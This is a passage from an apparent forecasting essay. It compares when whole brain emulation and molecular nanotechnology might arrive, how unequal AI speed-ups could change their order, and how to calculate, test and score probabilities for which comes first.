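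AI has done less for the harder problem of working out how the traced neurons behave. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) propose recording some of the activity in a piece of tissue, mapping all its wiring, and training a model to estimate the synapse strengths that best reproduce the recordings. They also report early success at inferring cell types and some molecular features from electron microscope images alone. If that works widely, software could replace some of the chemical measurements. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset that combines the wiring of a single zebrafish larva's brain with its activity, which researchers had to record in the living fish before AI could learn from it.

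### When a speed-up changes the order

Suppose path A needs 40 years and path B needs 60, and AI makes all the work on both ten times faster. They now take four and six years, so A still comes first, but its lead has shrunk from 20 years to two. The order stays the same even if the speed-up varies over time, as long as it is equal on both paths at every moment. A forecaster who expects AI to help both equally should move both dates earlier without changing her view of the order, though she has to allow for the two dates moving together when she calculates a probability.

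An unequal speed-up can reverse the order. If a path needs *T* years of work, and AI can make a share *s* of that work *k* times faster, the path takes

*T* × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

years. Suppose, for illustration, that AI can speed up 80% of path A and 95% of path B, in both cases twentyfold:

A: 40 × (0.20 + 0.80/20) = 9.6 years

B: 60 × (0.05 + 0.95/20) ≈ 5.9 years

Path B now finishes almost four years ahead, although it needed 20 years more work. The result depends on how strong the speed-up is:

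| Speed-up of the work AI can help with | Path A | Path B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 years | 60 years | A |
| Twofold | 24 | 31.5 | A |
| Fivefold | 14.4 | 14.4 | Tie |
| Twentyfold | 9.6 | 5.9 | B |
| Unlimited | 8 | 3 | B |

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied the same principle to programmers. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. If that other work took half the programmers' time, even instant coding would only double their output.

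In the example, the limits are eight years for A and three for B. With a very powerful AI, the order depends almost entirely on these limits rather than on the original 40 and 60 years.

For B to come first, the twentyfold speed-up also has to begin within about 26 years, assuming that the work AI can't help with is spread evenly along each path. If it began 30 years from now, A would have ten years of work left at the original pace and B would have 30. With the speed-up, they would finish in another 2.4 and 2.9 years, so A would still come first. If Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right about AI researchers, a large speed-up could begin well within those 26 years.

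The earlier illustrative totals, including unlisted problems, were 60 years for MNT and 59 for WBE. With totals this close, a small difference in how much AI helps each path would decide the order. At a twentyfold speed-up, every ten percentage points of work that AI can't help with adds almost six years to a path.

### Which path has more unavoidable waiting?

WBE may have more steps that AI can't speed up, partly because it requires experiments on living brains. Recording an hour of brain activity takes an hour, and an experiment on memories that form over a week takes at least a week. Animals have to grow up before anyone can record and scan them. A human emulation also requires a person who agrees to have their brain recorded in life and scanned after death, and a careful team would finish its tests on mice first.

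The laws that govern chemical bonds are already known, so an AI working on MNT could test thousands of tools and bearings in simulation before anyone built one. A program can score these designs automatically, and AI does best at tasks of that kind. The full simulations of CBN's carbon reaction got the outcome right, which is some encouragement for this approach. Once a machine could copy itself, making more might take only weeks.

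The opposite argument is that AI would speed up brain emulation more, because MNT's physical work is mostly done in sequence, so each delay at the bench delays the steps after it. Simulation helps only if it is accurate, and nobody can yet check a simulated diamond bearing against a real one. Brain researchers can save time by buying more microscopes and raising more animals. By Jain and Lichtman's count, mapping a worm's neural wiring became 40 times faster between the first map and a set of eight completed in two years. The tracing and modelling that follow are done on computers, and AI has large datasets to learn from.

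Robots could shorten the physical work on either path. *我国科学家实现二维量子材料异质结“AI造”* (Li, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a robot at Shanxi University that uses AI to recognise thin flakes of material and stack them at chosen angles. It made about 100 graphene structures in about 200 hours. In a harder test, the team made 44 attempts at a structure that can superconduct and measured 16 finished devices at very low temperature, nine of which superconducted. *AI-Run Robot Lab Creates Graphene and Builds Quantum Devices* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that Qumus, a system at Princeton University, plans, runs and revises its own experiments and has made graphene transistors without human intervention. Both robots handle flakes far larger than a single molecule, so they are not doing mechanosynthesis, but they show that AI can speed up delicate lab work as well as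 calculations.

Which technology AI helps more may depend on how capable the AI is. Systems like today's learn best from large sets of labelled examples, which brain mapping has and mechanosynthesis lacks, so a moderate speed-up probably favours WBE. A much stronger AI that could design molecular machines from physical theory would probably favour MNT, because it might find a shorter way to build the machines but couldn't make a living brain form memories any faster. This is only a weak reason to favour MNT, because such an AI might also work out the rules for neurons from far fewer recordings than people would need.

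### Choosing which to build first

People who control a large supply of AI labour could settle the order by deciding where to use it. Human chemists can't quickly retrain as neuroscientists, but an AI system might switch fields immediately. In the example above, an owner who used the twentyfold speed-up only on path A would finish it in 9.6 years. Path B, continuing at the human pace, would still have about 50 years to go, even though it would finish first if the AI worked on both paths.

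The economic motive now favours MNT. Hanson's argument that uploads would transform the economy assumed that human-level AI was hard to design. If an AI system can do contract law cheaply, an employer has little reason to pay for uploaded copies of a contract lawyer, and the copies could not earn enough to cover the cost of their hardware. MNT would keep its market because strong materials and efficient computers would be valuable whether people or AI systems designed them, and companies that run AI would be among the most eager buyers of better computers.

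Other motives for WBE would remain. Some people want to be uploaded to outlive their bodies. Medical research also pays for brain maps, and Januszewski and Jain hope theirs will eventually help with Alzheimer's disease, depression and schizophrenia. Some people who worry about AI have argued that emulations would be safer than designed minds because they would start with human motives, but this is mainly a reason to build emulations before powerful AI exists.

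Losing the economic motive would therefore probably delay cheap, widespread emulation more than it would delay the first human emulation. The WBE milestone requires only one emulation, at any price, and AI may make it cheap enough for a few wealthy enthusiasts to fund.

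## Calculating the probability that one comes first

Suppose a forecaster estimates that WBE will arrive in 2066 and MNT in 2086. The probability that WBE comes first also depends on how far off those dates could be. If neither could be wrong by more than five years, WBE is certain to come first. If the errors are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 years, the probability is only 61%.

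To get a probability for the order, she has to spread each forecast over many years, giving each year its own chance. She can then add up all the ways in which A could come before B:

P(A first) = the sum, over every year *t*, of P(A arrives in year *t*) × P(B arrives after year *t*)

For example, suppose A is equally likely to arrive in 2050 or 2080, and B is equally likely to arrive in 2060 or 2100. If A arrives in 2050, it is certainly first. If it arrives in 2080, it is first only if B arrives in 2100. The probability that A comes first is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

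The sum has a simple answer when both waits are independent and exponential, meaning that each technology has the same chance of arriving every year. That yearly chance, or rate, is one divided by the average wait. The chance that A comes first is A's rate divided by the sum of the two rates:

P(A first) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

*Unit Shiha Distribution and its Applications to Engineering and Medical Data* (2026) notes that engineers use the same ratio for the chance that a part's strength falls short of the stress on it. With average waits of 40 and 60 years, A has a 2.5% chance of arriving in any given year and B about 1.7%, so A comes first 60% of the time. The 20-year difference in average waits puts A's chance of coming first only ten percentage points above even.

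### Sandberg's model of brain emulation

Exponential waits are too crude for technologies that still need decades of work. The fullest published alternative covers only WBE. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used a method that draws a random value for each uncertain input, works out the resulting date, and repeats this many times. In each run, WBE arrives when the last of three requirements is ready:

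arrival = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

| Input | Sandberg's assumption |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Around the consensus of the 2007 workshop, give or take about one level |
| Budget for the computer | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely |
| Price of computing | Falls along an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off |
| Start of large-scale scanning research | Any time in the next 30 years |
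| Scanning | About 10 years after the start, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Neuroscience | Also counted from the start, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

The level of detail determines how much computing power the emulation needs, and the hardware is ready when the budget can buy that much. Because the price of computing is uncertain, Sandberg fitted a new curve to a random sample of past prices in each run.

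He made 100,000 runs. Among those in which WBE arrived at all, it arrived by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three-quarters. It arrived before 2040 in only 2.4%. Hardware was the bottleneck in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In 20% of them, computers never became powerful enough.

Sandberg then tried other assumptions about computing and left the rest of the model alone:

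| Computing assumption | Median | Middle half of dates | Runs that never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| An older dataset by the economist William Nordhaus, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential improvement | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None for lack of computing power |

The Nordhaus data move the median date for WBE from 2064 to 2059, but they also make WBE much less likely. The medians count only successful runs, which make up 80% of all runs with the original data and 49% with the Nordhaus data. Half of the successful runs reach WBE by the median date, so 40% of all runs have reached it by 2064 with the original data, and about 25% have reached it by 2059 with the Nordhaus data. Some of the speed-up is real, since the chance of WBE before 2040 rises to 10%. But a low ceiling on computing power also removes many slow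 runs in which emulating a brain takes a lot of computing power, and this makes the median of the remaining runs earlier.

The steady curve has no ceiling, but it follows the long-run trend and doesn't reflect the faster progress after 2000, so it puts WBE 51 years later. Sandberg wrote that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically". That is fair for his main conclusion, that WBE could go from very unlikely to likely within a few decades, but not for the order, since a change that large could easily put WBE after MNT instead of before it.

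He told readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combines probability distributions that were his own guesses. He thought the neuroscience input was the hardest to estimate, because researchers would have to learn a lot about the problem before they knew which past projects it resembled, and by then the comparison would come too late to help.

### Which inputs have dated

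The hardware input is the most outdated. Sandberg counted only processing speed because he thought storage would very likely be sufficient many years before speed was. Memory has turned out to be the tighter limit, and hardware may not be the overall bottleneck. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data. Schons points out that 1980s computers could already simulate a worm's few hundred neurons, so slow computers can't explain why nobody has emulated a worm.

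Two other assumptions make the hardware requirement too strict. Sandberg required the emulation to run in real time, while the WBE milestone allows any speed. He also capped the computer's budget at a billion dollars, but Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions in total. Schons puts it in the late 2040s, though he says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. His estimate assumes that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons.

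The start date, by contrast, has moved later. Sandberg used it to mean the point when small exploratory scans give way to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains, and he allowed any date from 2014 to 2044. If that shift hasn't happened yet, only 2026 to 2044 is left, and the average start moves from 2029 to 2035.

Because we now have better information about computers, an updated model would depend less on hardware, which has decades of price data, and more on neuroscience, where the uncertainty is harder to measure. Sandberg's range for neuroscience was little more than a guess, and it assumed that the problem of turning a scan into a working model can be solved.

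### A matching model for MNT

Nobody seems to have published a comparable model for MNT. Chris Phoenix thought engineers might scale up from assemblers to a factory within months, but he wouldn't give a date for the assembler itself. Foresight Institute's *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast* quotes a summary of his essay, in which he argued that nobody could give a sensible timeline.

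Ben Snodin's *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, written for the effective altruism movement, comes closest to giving a probability distribution. Snodin gave a 20–70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle and, if it is, a median arrival date of 2110. He thought researchers had made perhaps 10% of the necessary progress in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take 315 years, so the 2110 date assumes that progress will speed up a lot. He called his estimates "very made up and not stable".

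Snodin also gave a 4–5% chance of arrival by 2040. Most of it came from multiplying three guesses about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did:

- a 16% chance that such AI arrives by 2040
- a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible
- a 40% chance that, if both are true, AI delivers the nanotechnology by 2040

The product of the three guesses is about 3%, and he added 1–2% for nanotechnology that arrives without such AI. The first guess now looks much too low. Raising it to 80% and keeping the other two gives a product of 16%, about five times the original.

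Play-money traders are far more optimistic than Snodin. Manifold's *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* stood at 41% with 13 traders, and its *Will a complex nanoscale self-replicating assembler be developed before 2040?* stood at 53% with 36. Markets this small are weak evidence, whereas Snodin explained how he reached his estimate.

A simple model of MNT can still follow Sandberg's form. The model needs a start date because MNT has lacked a serious sponsor. *Engines of Creation* predicted assemblers within 30 years of 1986. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (Bayesian Investor, 2022) argued that this prediction assumed a government able to run something like the Manhattan Project, and that by the 1980s the United States no longer could. Private investors stayed away too, because the research might take 10 to 20 years and whoever paid for the first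 assembler might earn little from it, since competitors could use assemblers to build better ones.

The inputs below are invented for illustration. The stages mostly happen one after another, so the model adds up their durations instead of taking the latest finish date.

| Stage | Illustrative years |
|---|---|
| Wait for a large, well-funded programme | 0–30, all equally likely |
| Reliable chemistry | 15, standard deviation 6 |
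| A machine that copies itself | 25, standard deviation 10 |
| A factory | 5, standard deviation 2 |

If each stage after the first follows a bell curve and all four are independent, the median wait is 60 years, with a 50% chance that the wait is between about 50 and 70 years. A programme that began tomorrow would cut the median to 45 years. The range is much too narrow for a forecast built on guesses, because it doesn't account for the chance that the guesses are wrong.

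### Comparing two uncertain waits

Sandberg's median for WBE, 2064, is about 40 years away, and the illustrative median for MNT is 60 years away. To compare them, we need a wider spread than either model gives. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, is convenient because it rules out negative waits and allows very long ones. With a log standard deviation of 0.8, the true wait has roughly a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.2 of the median, which is 18 to 89 years for WBE and 27 to 134 for MNT.

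If A and B have medians *m*ᴬ and *m*ᴮ, the same log standard deviation *s*, and logs with correlation *r*, then

P(A first) = Φ( ln(*m*ᴮ/*m*ᴬ) / (*s* × √(2(1 − *r*))) )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. It gives 50% at zero and 84% at one. The top of the fraction measures how far ahead A is, and the bottom measures how uncertain that lead is.

The lead is ln(60/40), or 0.405. If the waits are independent, its standard deviation is 0.8 × √2, or 1.13. The lead is then 0.36 standard deviations, so the probability that WBE comes first is 64%. If the logs of the waits have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 0.51. The same lead is then 0.80 standard deviations, and the probability rises to 79%.

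Correlation between the two waits makes their order more certain, because anything that affects both equally, such as an equal speed-up from AI, can't change which is shorter. Only causes that affect one technology and not the other can change the order, and these account for less of the uncertainty when the correlation is higher. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure of the order with very little idea of the dates.

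This works only if the two medians differ. If both are 60 years, each technology has a 50% chance of coming first at any correlation below 1. Correlation can also be negative, for instance if the two fields compete for the same money or AI labour. At −0.5, WBE's chance falls to 62%. AI that speeds up one path more than the other changes the medians, so the forecaster has to adjust them separately from the correlation.

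### Allowing for "never"

The calculation so far assumes that both technologies will eventually arrive. But either might be impossible, or so hard that nobody ever finishes it, so the forecast needs a third outcome in which neither has arrived by a fixed date. Stopping the same yearly sum at that date gives the probability that each technology has come first by then. *Marshall-Olkin exponential shock model covering all range of dependence* (2020) sets out this method for systems with two possible causes of failure, where engineers want to know which occurs first and when.

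This example assumes an 80% chance that WBE is possible and a 50% chance that MNT is. The 80% is based on Sandberg's runs, although he warned readers not to treat their failure rate as a serious estimate. It accounts only for the chance that computers don't become powerful enough. The 50% is Snodin's guess for stiff molecular machinery that works in a vacuum, which is close to the MNT milestone. He gave only 5–25% to a version that is also very cheap and fast. Treating the two possibilities as independent gives four cases. The results below use independent lognormal waits and count arrivals by the end of 2100.

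| What is possible | Chance | WBE first | MNT first | Neither by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 59% | 32% | 9% |
| Only WBE | 40% | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Only MNT | 10% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Neither | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Weighting each row by its chance gives **55% for WBE first, 19% for MNT first and 26% for neither**. If at least one arrives by 2100, the chance that WBE is first is 74%, compared with 64% when both were assumed certain to arrive eventually. The difference comes mainly from assuming that MNT is more likely than WBE to be impossible, which is a judgement about chemistry and engineering rather than about how fast either field is moving.

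### Finding the inputs that matter

Each row below shows how far the answer moves when only the named input changes. The last column gives the share of futures in which WBE comes first, counting only those where at least one of the two technologies arrives by 2100. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Change | WBE first | MNT first | Neither | WBE's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
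| None | 55% | 19% | 26% | 74% |
| Waits correlated at 0.8 | 57% | 13% | 31% | 82% |
| Log standard deviation of 0.4 | 68% | 16% | 16% | 81% |
| MNT median of 2110 (Snodin) | 58% | 13% | 29% | 82% |
| MNT 20% likely to be possible | 59% | 8% | 33% | 89% |
| MNT certain to be possible | 47% | 38% | 15% | 55% |
| WBE 49% likely to be possible (Nordhaus data) | 34% | 23% | 43% | 59% |
| 30% chance that WBE needs MNT | 38% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
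| WBE median of 2125 (neuroscientists) | 23% | 27% | 50% | 47% |

Only the last change reverses the order. It replaces Sandberg's median with the median from the survey of 312 neuroscientists, and both sources are reasonable. The answer therefore depends most on how long WBE would take, and the best estimates of that differ by about 60 years. The chance that MNT is possible matters second most. A forecaster with only a week for more research should spend it on those two questions. The correlation between the waits matters less, even though it requires the most mathematics.

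Assuming that the two technologies' arrival dates are correlated makes the forecaster more confident about which will come first. It also makes it more likely that neither will arrive by 2100, because a delay to one usually comes with a delay to the other.

Changing one input at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. If the only change is to use the neuroscientists' median, MNT is slightly ahead. But if MNT is also only 20% likely to be possible, WBE leads again, by 27% to 11%. A forecaster would therefore also try the most plausible pairs of changes, or draw all the inputs at random as Sandberg did.

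Models of when human-level AI will arrive have the same weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews models that estimate the date from the computing power of the brain, and finds that modest changes to one biological estimate can move the date by decades. It still describes such models as useful because they force people to state their assumptions, which others can then examine. This is also the main benefit of calculating a probability for MNT and WBE. Two people who disagree about the order can compare inputs and may find that they differ only on, say, whether stiff molecular bearings are possible.

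### Recording and scoring the forecast

To be scored later, a forecast needs the exact wording of both milestones, its date, its deadline and a probability for each outcome. It should also specify who will decide whether a milestone has been met, or at least what evidence would count. The forecaster should save her inputs too, so that she can later tell whether a wrong forecast came from a bad input or from chance.

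A forecaster also needs a rule for near-ties. If a powerful AI delivered both technologies in the same month, people might argue for years over which met its milestone first. One solution is to add a fourth outcome, "within a year of each other". Suppose, for illustration, that technologies A and B have independent, exponentially distributed waiting times averaging 40 and 60 years, and that some event with an average wait of 24 years would bring both at once. A comes first 30% of the time, B comes first 20% of the time, and they arrive together in the other 50%. Without the joint event, the chances would be 60% for A and 40% for B, so the odds favor A by three to two in both cases.

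A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score. For each outcome, take the difference between the probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others), square it, and add up the results. Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 2. For the illustrative forecast of 55%, 19% and 26%:

| What happens by 2100 | Score |
|---|---|
| WBE comes first | 0.31 |
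| MNT comes first | 1.03 |
| Neither arrives | 0.89 |

Someone who gave each outcome one-third would score 0.67 whatever happened, so the illustrative forecast does better than equal odds only if WBE comes first. A single score is mostly luck, though, because an outcome that a good forecaster gives a 19% chance, such as MNT coming first, still happens about one time in five.

Metaculus keeps its question on the date of the first human emulation open until 2100 and may not settle it until 2300. To learn anything sooner, a forecaster can add questions about the most important inputs, with nearer deadlines. She might give separate probabilities that by 2031 someone will have emulated a worm, built a solid object layer by layer through mechanosynthesis, or made a tool that reloads and works again. For each question, she should write down in advance how a yes or a no would change her medians,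 because it is easy to explain away a surprise afterwards.

A lack of visible progress toward emulation should change a forecaster's estimate less than she might expect. Sandberg noted that if hardware is the last requirement to be met, emulations of smaller animals will give plenty of warning. If neuroscience is last, the breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of little apparent progress.
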